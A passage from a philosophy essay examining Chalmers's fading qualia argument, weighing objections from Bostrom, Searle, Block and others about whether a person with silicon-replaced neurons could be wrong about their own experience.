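Bostrom then argues that the quantity need not be a whole number. He assumes that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would have experiences, and he imagines building one from unreliable parts. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 when both inputs are 1 and output 0 otherwise, but his does so only 99 percent of the time. On a lucky run, every gate gives the correct output, so the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one. The chance of this is about 1 in 23,000 for a run of only a thousand gate operations, and it would be vastly smaller for a program complex enough to produce a mind, but Bostrom's argument only requires that a lucky run be possible.

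Bostrom then considers a series of computers whose gates are less and less reliable, where each computer has a lucky run of this kind. At the far end of the series, the gates' outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. A computer like that isn't running the program, even if it passes through the right states by chance, so Bostrom takes it to have no experience. He finds it implausible that experience stops at a sharp cutoff. Because all the gates in a given computer are equally unreliable, there is also no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same, so that one of the computers in between might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience.

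It isn't obvious what 0.3 of a pain would be if it felt just like a whole one. Bostrom replies that there is less pain in the same sense as when one subject feels it instead of two. He suggests that subjects may also come in fractions. This explains what the quantity measures, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks each subject either exists or doesn't.

If Joe's experience faded in this way, the uniforms would still look bright red to him, all the distinctions between shades would remain, his headache would still throb, and he would be right about all of this. There would be less of this experience than the original person has, but its quality would be the same, so there would be no change in quality for Joe to miss. Bostrom argues that this possibility undermines the fading qualia argument, though he accepts that there may be other good reasons to believe in organizational invariance.

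Bostrom's argument about computers, however, gives no reason to expect this kind of fading in Joe's brain. The computers' amount of experience falls because their gates become less reliable, which is a change in functional organization. Joe's chips are exactly as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Bostrom also assumes that computers can be conscious, which defenders of the biological view usually deny. They can use his idea of a quantity of experience, but they would need their own reason to think that the quantity depends on how much of the brain is alive.

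Mogensen raises a dilemma for anyone who uses Bostrom's idea against Chalmers. If the quality of experience stays the same however far the quantity falls, Robot has a small amount of the original person's experience and is therefore conscious. If the quality stays the same only up to the final step, a single replacement eliminates vivid experience. Chalmers rejects this kind of sudden disappearance, and Bostrom does not object.

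Robot's having even a trace of experience would defeat the biological view, but the objection that experience would disappear suddenly is easier to answer. If the quantity of experience is proportional to the number of living neurons, the last neuron supports about a hundred-billionth of the original amount. Replacing it takes the quantity from almost zero to zero, which is consistent with a continuous law. Vividness then stops having a value rather than dropping to zero, just as the average height of the people in a room stops having a value when the last person leaves. Mogensen makes a similar point elsewhere in his reply to Chalmers. If someone repeatedly writes a sentence about bright yellow socks in ever fainter handwriting, the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left to read.

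Even so, this version of the view implies that a single living neuron in an otherwise silicon brain would make the difference between having a tiny quantity of vivid experience of a whole basketball game and having no experience at all. Defenders of the biological view would avoid saying that Joe is wrong about anything, but many people would find this implication at least as hard to believe as Joe's being wrong.

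The table sets out what each form of fading would mean for Joe's judgments.

| Form of fading | What Joe says | What is true | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duller qualities | The uniforms look dazzling | They look dull, though still brighter than the floor | Large if intensity has an absolute scale, otherwise little or none |
| Fewer distinctions | All 45 pairs of red cards look different | 20 of the pairs look the same | 20 pairs out of 45, and more if further shades merge |
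| One sense at a time | The uniforms look vivid | He has no visual experience | Total for sight and none for the other senses, until chips replace their neurons too |
| Less experience of the same quality | The uniforms look vivid | They do, but there is less of the experience | None |

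## Why the halfway subject could not notice

Joe says that the uniforms look vivid, but a person can say something false without believing it. If Joe privately knew that his experience was fading but could not get his voice to say so, he would not be mistaken about his experience, and Chalmers's objection to a confused subject would not apply. The same-judgment premise excludes this possibility because it covers what Joe judges as well as what he says.

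### A patient who knows but cannot say

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient who, contrary to the premise, might notice his experience fading. The patient's brain is deteriorating and he is slowly going blind, so his doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex. The deterioration continues, and they add more chips until his whole brain is silicon. Searle thought several outcomes were conceivable. The patient's mental life might go on as before. It might go on while his body became paralyzed, so that he heard the doctors declare him brain dead and could not correct them. Or his experience might shrink while his behavior stayed the same. In this last case, he hears his own voice report a red object and wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he no longer controls what he says.

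Searle offered these cases only as conceivable. He thought it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He wanted to show that consciousness and behavior are independent, since one patient's consciousness fades away while his behavior continues, and the other is paralyzed but still conscious. For that purpose, what happens inside the first patient's head hardly matters as long as he says the right words.

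Searle explains the fading case by supposing that the regions responsible for consciousness are decaying while the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. Two different brains fit this description, and Chalmers's argument applies to only one of them. In the first, the chips alone run the body, from the eyes and ears to the muscles, while some living tissue that no longer controls anything operates independently. A patient with this brain could well be horrified. Searle mentions people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be completely paralyzed and fully conscious. But this patient would not be a functional isomorph of his former self, so the same-judgment premise would not apply to him. In the second brain, each chip does exactly what its neuron did and every surviving neuron carries on as before. Joe has this kind of brain, and Chalmers argues that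 nobody who does could be secretly horrified.

### No room for a new belief

Chalmers starts from the claim that some process in a system must correspond to each of its beliefs, even if the belief never affects behavior. Searle's patient believes that he is going blind, wants to cry out and is amazed at his own voice, so his head must contain processes corresponding to all of this. But his head works just as the original person's does, down to the single neuron, and the original person is enjoying a basketball game and has none of these thoughts.

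The living neurons cannot produce the amazement, because they are among the neurons that supported the enjoyment and they still function as they did then. The chips cannot produce it either, at least in Searle's view, since he would hardly attribute thoughts to them. The only other possible source is some interaction between neurons and silicon that does not affect any processing, and Chalmers regards such an interaction as magic. He concludes that there is "no room" in the system for the new belief.

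A defender of the biological view might object that replacing neurons could change the subject's beliefs even if each surviving neuron fires on schedule. If only living tissue carries thought, each replacement shrinks the living pattern, and the smaller pattern might be a different belief, just as deleting the first three letters of "nowhere" leaves "here". Chalmers answers that the contents of thoughts would then depend on material by an arbitrary and capricious rule, under which the same organization meant delight in neurons and despair in silicon. He can just about imagine that new material might change a few experiences from red to blue, but he considers it a far greater change to turn the thought that this is a nice game into the thought that one is stuck in a horror movie.

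The gap looks smaller still if we follow the patient's thoughts. He hears the question, tries to answer it, hears himself give the wrong answer, tries again and begins to despair. Each thought is a sensible response to the one before. Yet in his brain, one event leads to the next exactly as it would in somebody who sees a red object, says so and waits for the next question. His remaining neurons would have to produce a separate, coherent train of thought, and keep doing so as the surgeons replaced more of them, but nothing in the brain would explain how. It therefore seems reasonable to accept Chalmers's reply in the case of Searle's patient, provided the patient is an isomorph.

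### What the reply assumes about belief

Even so, the reply shows only that Joe forms no new judgments. The same-judgment premise also requires that he keep the original person's judgments. He might still say that the uniforms are bright while having no opinion about how they look, or only a remnant of one.

A functional account of belief would exclude this. On this account, to believe that it is raining is to be in a state that the sight or sound of rain typically causes, and that leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Joe is in all the same states of this kind as the original person, so he has the same beliefs, including those about his experience. Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming a "functional construal of judgment" when he says that Joe judges himself to have experiences he lacks. His case against new beliefs requires only the weaker assumption that a belief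 makes some difference to how a system works. In discussing dancing qualia, he adds that even people who reject the functional account should find it very implausible that swapping one circuit for an equivalent one could create significant new judgments.

Someone who thinks that experience needs biology may well think the same about belief. Searle holds that our only notion of an unconscious mental state comes from conscious states. He also distinguishes real mental states from "as-if" ones, such as the thirst people attribute to a dry lawn. A follower of Searle could say that as Joe's consciousness fades, more and more of his apparent judgment is only as-if judgment. He would then say false things about the uniforms without believing them.

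A dualist about thought has another answer. In *Dualism all the way down*, Yetter-Chappell (2022) argues that if experiences are non-physical, then the subjects who have them, and their mental states, must be at least partly non-physical too. She is defending epiphenomenalism, the theory that brain processes produce experiences that have no effects. Her opponents point out that a physical duplicate of a person that had no experiences would say "Itchiness feels like this" because of the same brain processes, and argue that if the duplicate's belief is unjustified, so is the person's. Yetter-Chappell replies that the duplicate does not share the belief, because the itch itself is part of it. In a comment on *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Alex Popescu applies this to Joe. Popescu argues that a dualist about experience must also be a dualist about thought, because thoughts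 would otherwise lose contact with the experiences they are about, and that this would undo Chalmers's argument.

For such a dualist, a belief could be somewhere other than the brain. Chalmers exempts any "dualist of a very strong variety" from his reply, so he offers this opponent little more than the complaint about capricious rules. That complaint still has some force. In Yetter-Chappell's theory, laws of nature connect brain processes with the experiences that make up our thoughts. To produce Searle's patient, those laws would have to turn contented thoughts into horrified ones whenever chips replaced neurons. A simpler law, on which all experience depends on living tissue, would make Joe's conscious thoughts fade along with his sight and hearing, so he would neither notice the loss nor firmly deny it.

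The view that Joe's judgments fade along with his experience is a real alternative to the same-judgment premise when all of his experience fades, but it is much less plausible when the surgeons replace one sense at a time. Suppose they have replaced only his visual system. The neurons he thinks with are all alive and are doing what they did when the original person judged that the uniforms looked vivid. Anyone who ties belief to biology therefore has no reason to say that this judgment has faded. Nor does anyone who ties belief to consciousness in general, because Joe can still hear the crowd and feel his headache. To deny that Joe makes the original person's judgment, they would have to say that the missing visual experience was part of that judgment.

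### Beliefs that contain an experience

Chalmers himself later defended a view of this kind about some judgments in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), which develops an idea he had sketched in *The Conscious Mind*. His example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows every physical fact about color vision but has never seen anything in color. When Mary first sees a red thing and attends to how it looks, she can form a belief that she might put as "I am having *this*". She uses the experience as its own sample, without having to describe the quality as the one that red things cause, so the experience is part of the belief. Yetter-Chappell compares this to humming a song while trying to recall its name.

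Chalmers pictures the belief as having a slot that the quality of the experience fills. He imagines a second Mary who is physically and functionally identical to the first, but who gets from red things the experience that the first Mary would get from grass. A different quality fills her slot, so the two women learn different things. The picture also explains why a belief of this kind cannot be false. Its content comes from the experience it is about, so if the experience changes, the belief changes too.

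When Joe attends to a uniform and thinks "I am having *this*", "this" picks out pale pink, where for the original person it picked out bright red. His judgment therefore differs from the original person's, and it is true. In 1995 Chalmers had called Joe "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience" and incapable of getting in touch with it. By the standard of the later theory, that was an overstatement. It is also hard to reconcile with Chalmers's 1997 remark, quoted in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson 2024), that anyone who has an experience automatically stands in an intimate epistemic relation to it. If so, Joe stands in that relation to his experience of pale pink.

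The two works do not strictly contradict each other. Chalmers claims in 2003 only that we can conceive of functional twins with different beliefs, and if organizational invariance is a law of nature, no such twins exist. But in Joe's story that law is assumed to be false, so we cannot also assume that he shares all the original person's beliefs. As an essay on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga explains, if some judgments contain experiences, then functional organization settles all of a person's judgments only if it settles those experiences, which is what Chalmers is trying to prove.

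One may still wonder how Joe can think about the pink he experiences. By hypothesis, whether he experiences pink or red makes no difference to any process in his brain, including those by which he attends to the uniform. The philosopher Robert Kirk, whose objection Yetter-Chappell discusses, pressed a similar point against epiphenomenalism. Kirk supposed that the brain also produces minute electrical patterns that mirror its activity but have no effect on it. Nobody could think about those patterns merely because their own brain produced them, so it is unclear why anyone could think about experiences that also have no effect on the brain. Yetter-Chappell answers that a person's experiences, unlike the electrical patterns, are part of the person.

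Her answer may explain how Joe can be right, but his true belief is of little use to him because it never makes him say "pink" or hesitate over the word "dazzling". Chalmers acknowledges a related limit, that people can be mistaken about whether one of their beliefs is of the infallible kind.

### Comparing two experiences

The guarantee of truth is also narrow, because Chalmers restricts it to a belief about the same experience that the belief contains. People can be wrong when they apply an old concept to a new experience, as when someone who expects a burn briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. They can also be wrong when they believe they are not having some experience, or when they compare two experiences, even if they point to both.

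In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* (2006), John Hawthorne shows how such a comparison can fail. He describes two physical duplicates, Fred and Twin Fred, who both hear that the right side of their visual field will change color several times during the next five minutes without their noticing. Fred has been told a lie, and his whole field stays red, while the right side of Twin Fred's field does switch between red and blue.

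After two minutes, each of them attends to his left side and thinks "Thus is thus", using "thus" both times for the quality there, so the thought is trivially true. A minute later, each uses the first "thus" for the left side and the second for the right. Both men are correct, because Twin Fred's right side is red at that moment. After four minutes they repeat the comparison. Fred is correct again, but Twin Fred is wrong, because his right side is now blue. Each "thus" still refers to the quality he is pointing to, and only the comparison is false.

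Hawthorne uses the story against philosophers who combine dualism with the theory that the content of a word like "thus" is just the quality it picks out. On that theory, Twin Fred's correct comparison at three minutes has the same content as his trivial thought at two minutes, although he had good reason to hesitate over the comparison. Hawthorne does not think it obvious that someone like Twin Fred is possible, but if such a person is possible, someone can judge each of two experiences correctly and still be wrong about whether they are alike.

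Joe makes the opposite mistake with the ten red cards, whose shades have merged into two in his experience. He judges that all ten look different, so he is wrong about 20 of the 45 pairs. He can still point to the look of each card in turn and make ten true judgments. If the two remaining shades also merged, he would be wrong about all 45 pairs, but his ten pointing judgments would still be true.

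Chalmers thinks that most public words for experiences get their reference from outside things, such as the objects that typically cause the experiences, but he suggests that words for similarity and difference may be an exception. If he is right, "different" means the same for Joe as for everyone else, so an unusual meaning of the word cannot explain away his mistake. The slot theory makes the mistake look even stranger, because the same quality fills both slots when Joe compares two merged shades, so he believes that a single shade differs from itself.

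### Describing an experience

Whether Joe is right to call his experience red or vivid depends more on what he means. Chalmers distinguishes a personal sense of "red experience", the kind that red things typically cause in the speaker, from a communal sense, the kind they typically cause in the speaker's community. If Joe has had his chips since birth, his experience is red only in the personal sense.

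A mistake in the communal sense would not show that Joe was out of touch with his own mind. Chalmers cites the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, who argues from the biology of color blindness that a small fraction of the population may experience red and green the other way round. If such people exist, they are wrong to think that tomatoes look the same to them as to others, but their mistake is about other people's experience. Joe could be wrong in the same way when he believes that the uniforms look vivid, if "vivid" means roughly as intense as other people's experience of bright things.

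Joe's complaint about his headache is harder to excuse in this way. If he feels only a twinge and believes what he says, his belief is false no matter how he learned the word "headache".

### Noticing a change

Vacchablogga proposes avoiding the problem of contained experiences by relying only on judgments about change. Even if functional organization does not determine everything Joe believes about his present experience, it may determine whether he believes that his experience has changed. Joe wrongly believes that it has not.

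This repair narrows the argument, because a Joe who was born with his chips is right to say that nothing has faded, and only a patient in the middle of the operation is wrong to say it.

The patient's mistake may be about the past rather than the present. To judge that red looks the same as it did last week, he needs a concept of how it looked then, and last week's experience is no longer there to supply its content. Chalmers thinks that lasting concepts like this probably get their content from some combination of faint imagery, dispositions to have that imagery, and dispositions to recognize the quality when it returns. If the chips have faded the patient's imagery too, his idea of how red used to look may have become paler along with his experience. He would then judge correctly how the uniforms look now but be mistaken about how they used to look.

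Chalmers also mentions experimental evidence that people find it hard to reidentify exact shades after a delay. It is therefore easier to accept that someone could falsely believe nothing had changed over a long operation than that they could be mistaken about an experience they are having now. Poor memory would be a weaker explanation if the surgeons finished between one basket and the next in a basketball game. The dancing qualia argument therefore makes the change sudden.

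### How much error is left

If Joe's colors have all paled in the same proportion, and the differences between them have shrunk without disappearing, he is wrong about little. His pointing judgments are true, and he is right about which colors differ and which are brighter. If he was born with his chips, he is also right that nothing has changed. He still overestimates his headache, but "systematically wrong" would be a strong description of him. Chalmers has a better case where shades have merged, because Joe then judges that two cards look different to him when they look the same, and his true judgments about each card don't make up for that error.

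If visual experience needs visual neurons and Joe's visual system is all silicon, he has no visual experience for "*this*" to point to, so the excuse fails completely. Chalmers discusses a zombie version of Mary, who has no experiences at all. He thinks it most plausible that her supposed belief about how red things look has no content, because no experience supplies it. Joe is in the same position when he tries to point to the look of the uniforms.

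Unlike the zombie, he can hear the crowd and feel his headache, so he knows what an experience is. He can believe, with full understanding, that there is something it is like for him to look at the uniforms, but that belief is false. He also wrongly believes that red and yellow look different to him. He can no longer form the only belief about his sight that could not have been false.

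## Whether a rational person could be so wrong

Some actual people seem to be as wrong about what they see as Joe would be if his visual system were all silicon, so the size of his mistake does not show that such a case is impossible. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone could make such a mistake while thinking clearly. His argument therefore needs the rationality premise, that Joe is rational and unimpaired.

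### What counts as rational

Chalmers does not define "rational" or "functional pathology", but his remarks about Joe show roughly what he means. Joe draws sensible conclusions from his other beliefs and seems perfectly reasonable in conversation. He attends to the game just as the original person does, so he is not distracted. No psychiatric disorder biases his thinking, and he doesn't make up stories to cover gaps in what he knows. His belief-forming mechanisms work as well as the original person's.

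An observer could check most of this by talking to Joe, but Chalmers infers the claim about Joe's mechanisms from the stipulation that Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person. He reasons that if the original person's mechanisms work well, Joe's must too, because they have the same pattern of cause and effect.

These conditions are meant to set Joe apart from people with Anton syndrome, who deny their own blindness. Chalmers argues that once someone's belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, they might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Ned Block, who invented the example of the radio-linked population, discusses a similar condition in which people paralyzed on one side deny their paralysis. When a doctor asks them to raise the paralyzed arm, some say they are moving it, although they can see it lying still. Block admits that in the videos he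 has watched, nobody asks these patients what they are experiencing, as opposed to what their arm is doing. He also grants that they are not fully rational, since they try to walk and fall over.

Chalmers therefore claims only that a rational subject with unimpaired mechanisms cannot be massively wrong about their own experience. He allows that other conscious subjects can be. This restriction is fair as long as an impairment can be recognized by something other than the mistake itself. Otherwise he could dismiss every counterexample as a case of impairment, and the coherence premise would be true by definition. Doctors can recognize the patients' impairments from their brain damage, invented stories and falls. Joe shows no such signs, and Chalmers concludes that nothing is wrong with him.

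### Joe's introspection as a pathology

In 2023 Block objected that this conclusion does not follow. He assumes for the sake of argument that chips could do the work of neurons. He also agrees that experience would not vanish with a single replacement, because he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which losing one neuron has a massive effect. So he accepts that if silicon cannot support experience, there could be someone like Joe. But he rejects the description of Joe as free of pathology.

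An experience normally affects what a person believes about it, so that someone who has an experience of pink can judge that they are having one. Joe's experience of pink has no such effect. He judges that he is seeing bright red, and if a friend suggests that the uniforms look pink to him, he denies it. Block asks why this failure of introspection should not count as a pathology. Joe seems sensible only if we forget that, by stipulation, what he says about his experience is false.

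Chalmers can answer that Joe's introspection works exactly as the original person's does. Block agrees that Joe is normal if we consider only which events cause which others and ignore what they feel like, but not if we also ask whether his experiences lead him to true beliefs about them. Block can find no reason why someone without a prior theory of consciousness would have to prefer the purely causal description. Someone might prefer it because they think that organization determines experience, so that nobody with a normal organization could have experiences that didn't match their beliefs. But the argument is supposed to establish this, so Block concludes that it begs the question.

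Block objects to replacing a general definition with a list of the conditions known to make people misjudge their experience, such as distraction and self-deception. Joe has none of these, but Block points out that the list would have to end with something like "and any other condition that makes introspection unreliable". If Joe's experience has faded, having chips in place of neurons is one of those conditions, and leaving it out assumes that it does not make introspection unreliable. Block also thinks a list drawn from everyday life is a poor substitute for an account of how experience produces judgments, which philosophers cannot discover by reflection alone.

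Block illustrates the point with a theory he does not take very seriously, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Suppose they are right and the chips contain no microtubules. Joe then has fewer microtubules than the original person, so one would expect him to have less experience, but the thought experiment guarantees that he will talk as if he had just as much. Block does not think this should trouble Hameroff and Penrose. They can say that microtubule activity causes an ordinary person's reports, which is why the reports are accurate, and that something else causes Joe's. Block gives the same answer for his own, vaguer view that consciousness depends on something in our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character.

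This example helps with a worry about Block's objection. If Joe's only problem were his false beliefs about his experience, calling him pathological would just be another way of saying that he was mistaken. But some versions of the biological view identify each experience with a biological process. On those versions, the original person's visual experience helped cause his belief that the uniforms looked vivid. When Joe's visual system is silicon, chips cause the same belief without any visual experience. We can describe this difference in how he comes to hold the belief without mentioning that the belief is false.

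An epiphenomenalist cannot describe the difference this way. If experiences have no effects, the original person's experience did not cause his belief either, and Joe has lost only a reliable match between experience and belief. Block's term "pathology" therefore fits a physicalist view that identifies experiences with biological processes better than a dualist view on which they have no effects.

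### Three standards for an unimpaired subject

People can mean at least three things when they call someone rational and unimpaired. They may mean that the person reasons well from the information available, that the person's belief-forming mechanisms play their normal causal roles, or that those mechanisms generally produce true beliefs. In ordinary life, someone who meets one of these conditions usually meets all three, but it is possible to meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

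Suppose a glaciologist measures the height of her camp near the coast with a barometric altimeter, which senses air pressure and converts it into a height. She set it correctly yesterday, but a storm overnight has lowered the air pressure by 12 hectopascals. Near sea level, pressure drops by about 1 hectopascal for every 8.3 meters of height, so the altimeter now reads about 100 meters too high. She doesn't know that the pressure has changed, so her result is wrong by that amount even though she reads the dial carefully, repeats the measurement and does the arithmetic correctly.

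Nobody would call her irrational. The altimeter has no broken parts either. Its metal capsule expands by the right amount for the pressure, and its needle turns by the right angle. Whether the altimeter is working properly depends on whether we mean its parts or the heights it shows.

Joe is like the glaciologist and her altimeter combined. He reasons well from the signals that reach the parts of his brain he thinks with, and every part of his brain, living or silicon, plays its normal causal role. But if his experience has faded, his beliefs about it are no longer generally correct. Schwitzgebel makes a similar comparison in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, which cites Block with approval. He describes someone who sees a red tree through a device that turns the tree's light green.

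| What "rational and unimpaired" means | Does Joe qualify? | Is the coherence premise plausible in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons well from the available information | Yes | Not without further support, because good reasoning from misleading information leads to false beliefs |
| Has mechanisms with normal causal roles | Yes | Perhaps for people with living brains, but that leaves silicon open |
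| Has mechanisms that track the truth about experience | No, if his experience has faded | Yes, almost by definition |

The coherence premise is easiest to believe if "unimpaired" means that a subject's mechanisms track the truth, since someone whose beliefs about their experience are generally correct is not systematically wrong about it. But then the rationality premise is false, because Joe is wrong by stipulation. If the standard is instead good reasoning or normal causal roles, the rationality premise is true, but the coherence premise is no longer obvious. An argument that used a different meaning in each premise would be invalid.

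To exclude Joe, Chalmers needs the claim that conscious beings can generally form accurate judgments about their experiences when they are not distracted or irrational. He does make this claim, but in one passage of his 1995 article he says only that a conscious being with the right concepts is at least capable of forming "reasonable judgments" about its experiences. Joe might meet this weaker standard, since his judgments could be reasonable in the way that the glaciologist's figure was.

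His argument does better if the standard is normal causal roles, which he relies on when he infers from Joe's organization that Joe's mechanisms work well. This standard doesn't beg the question, because saying that Joe's parts have their normal causal roles implies nothing about what he experiences. The coherence premise then becomes the substantive claim that any conscious subject who reasons well and whose mechanisms have normal causal roles is broadly right about their own experience. A reader who is undecided about silicon can understand this claim and ask what supports it. Block is right that the claim does not follow from the meaning of "pathology", but it could still be true, and the evidence that ordinary people's judgments match their experience might give some reason to believe it.

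Chalmers also has a reason for judging impairment by causal roles that does not depend on his own theory. He observes in *The Conscious Mind* that researchers infer that a patient's consciousness is unusual from the patient's unusual functioning. This makes it natural to think of an impairment as a fault in functioning. But this method could never detect an impairment like Joe's, just as the engineer could not find the altimeter's error by inspecting its parts. So the fact that doctors have never diagnosed such a condition is weak evidence that it is impossible.

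### What remains strange about Joe

Chalmers could reply that the glaciologist's mistake is nothing like Joe's, because she is wrong about the height of a camp, which she knows only through an instrument, while Joe is wrong about an experience he is having at that moment. He feels a mild twinge and believes that his head is throbbing. It seems odd to say that a faulty signal misled him about the twinge, as though he had to learn about his own pain from an instrument.

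Asking what evidence Joe has makes this reply more precise. If the twinge is part of his evidence, he believes something that his evidence contradicts, and it is no longer clear that he reasons well. A defender of the biological view would then have to say that chips can make someone reason badly even though each step of his thinking leads to the next just as it did before. If the twinge is not part of his evidence, someone can feel a mild pain, attend to it closely, and have no reason to think that it is mild. A defender of the biological view can accept either answer, but both are hard to accept.

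Joe's mistake is also harder to correct. The glaciologist could find her error by checking a map or by taking the altimeter down to the beach, where it would read 100 meters. Joe can look at the uniforms again and concentrate as hard as he likes, but he will be as convinced as before.

Joe could still learn of his loss by inference from outside evidence, though not by introspection. Suppose he accepted the biological view and a surgeon showed him scans of the silicon in his visual system. He might conclude that he had no visual experience, however vivid the uniforms seemed. If the surgeon showed the same scans to the original person by mistake, that person would reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, since the two are isomorphs. Only Joe would be right, but neither could tell by introspection which of the two he was.

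Block grants that Joe is strange, but attributes the strangeness to how the case is set up. Joe's experience changes, while everything other people can observe about him, which would normally reveal that experience, stays the same. Block compares this to texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The message is evidence that he used to have some, but it would be misleading if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago, complete with the message and all other traces of a past. Ordinary life has no precedent for error on this scale, but the absurdity of such error does not prove that the world is old.

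Chalmers uses almost the same example for the opposite purpose. In discussing dancing qualia, he says that we should not take such a case seriously merely because it is logically possible, any more than we should take seriously the idea that the world began five minutes ago. Since he offers a plausibility argument rather than a proof, Block's point that unprecedented error is possible does not refute him. But the comparison does not settle the matter in his favor, because we have no reason to suspect that the world is brand new, whereas an undecided reader thinks that consciousness may well depend on biology. For that reader, Joe's case follows from a theory that has some chance of being true.

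Block also finds a separation between experience and thought less surprising than Chalmers does, because he holds that perceiving and thinking are different kinds of process. He argues, for example, that infants between about four and eleven months old perceive colors before they have any color concepts. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that these perceptions are conscious, but he thinks the indirect evidence is strong. If he is right, someone can have an experience without being able to make judgments about it. This makes the separation somewhat more credible, but Joe's condition is still stranger than the infants', because he has all the concepts he needs and applies them wrongly.

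Mogensen finds Block's complaint about circularity understandable and thinks Chalmers's assumptions about how people know their own experience need to be clearer and better supported. But he also thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone found a "successful patch" for the argument.

A repair of this kind requires an objection to the idea of Joe that doesn't rely on a disputed notion of pathology. One candidate is the principle that a conscious subject who reasons well and attends closely to a present experience can discover any large mistake they have made about it. This principle distinguishes Joe from the glaciologist without mentioning impairment. But a defender of the biological view can reject it because, when Joe attends to his headache, his brain goes through the same pattern of activity as the original person's, and so produces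 the same verdict whether he feels a throb or a twinge.

The repair would therefore have to give some reason to think that attending to an experience reveals it even in a partly silicon brain. On Chalmers's later theory, some beliefs contain the experiences they are about. This connects beliefs to experiences directly, but it does so for Joe too, which makes him less mistaken and his case more plausible.

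## The evidence that experience and judgment go together

Chalmers treats the coherence premise as an empirical generalization, and does not claim to know by reflection alone that someone like Joe is impossible. He says that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are rational and attentive can generally judge their own experience accurately. The premise therefore depends on how strong the evidence for it is, and on whether that evidence also applies to brains that are partly silicon.

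### The pattern in familiar cases

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers states the generalization as two principles. The reliability principle is that people's judgments about their own experience are mostly correct, so someone who thinks they have just felt a pain usually has. The detectability principle is that people can usually notice the experiences they have. Both principles have exceptions. A distracted person may mistake a loud noise for a pain, someone may call a crimson experience maroon, and some experiences may pass too quickly for anyone to attend to them. But Chalmers thinks the principles hold far too often to be a coincidence.

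Experience also fades in everyday life, and Chalmers argues that functioning always fades with it. As he drifts off to sleep, he does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, unless he has begun to dream, and then he probably is having them. A dog's experience of color is poorer than a person's, and its visual system distinguishes fewer colors. Joe would break this pattern, because his experience fades while his functioning stays the same.

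Falling asleep is better evidence than a dog's color vision. People can remember what falling asleep was like, although drowsiness makes their reports less reliable. A dog can't report its experience, so we infer that its color experience is poorer from the fact that it distinguishes fewer colors. That inference already assumes that experience and functioning go together, so the example can't independently confirm it.

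### How the structure of experience matches what people can report

The coherence premise is about people's judgments about their experience, such as "this looks vivid to me". Chalmers puts more weight on a wider principle that does not require such judgments. He uses the word "awareness" for information that is directly available to guide many kinds of behavior, including speech in creatures that can talk. What a person sees in front of them is in awareness, but their knowledge that there is a bicycle downstairs is not, because they have to recall it before they can use it. His principle of structural coherence says that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of awareness, and vice versa.

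Chalmers (1995) explains the standard example, color, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. The colors people experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so they form a three-dimensional space. The visual system also analyzes light along three axes and passes this information on to later processes. In *The Conscious Mind*, he adds that an intense pain takes up more of a person's later processing than a faint one, and that people both experience and represent more detail at the center of the visual field than at its edges.

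We cannot use structural coherence to work out what red is like for anyone, because all the relations of similarity and difference among a person's colors could stay the same if their experiences of red and green changed places. But the principle conflicts with most of the ways Joe's experience might fade. When he looks at the ten red cards from the earlier example, his brain registers differences between all 45 pairs, but only 25 pairs look different to him. His headache occupies his thoughts as much as a throbbing pain would, although he feels only a twinge.

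This lets Chalmers object to Joe without calling him rational or unimpaired, so he does not have to answer Block's complaint about the word "pathology". But he cannot assume the whole principle at the start of the argument. The principle implies that there is experience wherever there is awareness, and Robot has awareness, so anyone who accepted it as a law for every system would already believe that Robot was conscious. Chalmers can exclude Joe with a weaker version, which says that if a subject is conscious at all, the structure of their experience mirrors the structure of their awareness. Someone undecided about Robot could accept this version.

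### What the human record leaves open

Schwitzgebel (2026) observes in *AI and Consciousness* that every being people generally recognize as conscious is biological. The familiar cases therefore never separate the effect of a brain's organization from the effect of its material. Chalmers, writing in 1995, concedes that his data are logically compatible with a theory that only certain biochemical systems are conscious, and even with the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years.

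Suppose there are two hypotheses, one that organization suffices for experience and the other that biology is also needed. Suppose too that someone could check people's judgments about their experience directly, and that on either hypothesis an attentive person is right 98 percent of the time. This invented figure is the same for both hypotheses because everyone in the sample has both the organization and the biology. If 100 people each make one judgment, the probability that exactly 98 are right is about 27 percent on either hypothesis, so that result would not favor one over the other.

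The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Here it is 1. We update on evidence by multiplying our starting odds by this ratio, so the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. More judgments from ordinary people would not change them either.

| Case | If organization suffices | If biology is also needed | Has anyone observed such a case? |
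|---|---|---|---|
| A person at the basketball game | Vivid experience, and a belief that it is vivid | The same | Yes |
| A person falling asleep | Experience and functioning fade together | The same | Yes |
| A dog looking at colors | Limited color experience and limited discrimination | The same | Yes, though only its behavior |
| Joe | Vivid experience, and a belief that it is vivid | Faint experience, and a belief that it is vivid | No |
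| Robot | Vivid experience, and reports that it is vivid | No experience, and reports that it is vivid | No |

Only the last two cases could help us decide between the hypotheses. Suppose that half-silicon subjects would judge their experience correctly 98 percent of the time if organization suffices, but only 10 percent of the time if biology is also needed. If we knew that one of Joe's judgments was correct, the likelihood ratio would be 9.8, and the probability that organization suffices would rise from 50 percent to about 91 percent. But Joe would say the same things under either hypothesis, and we have no other way to check whether he is right.

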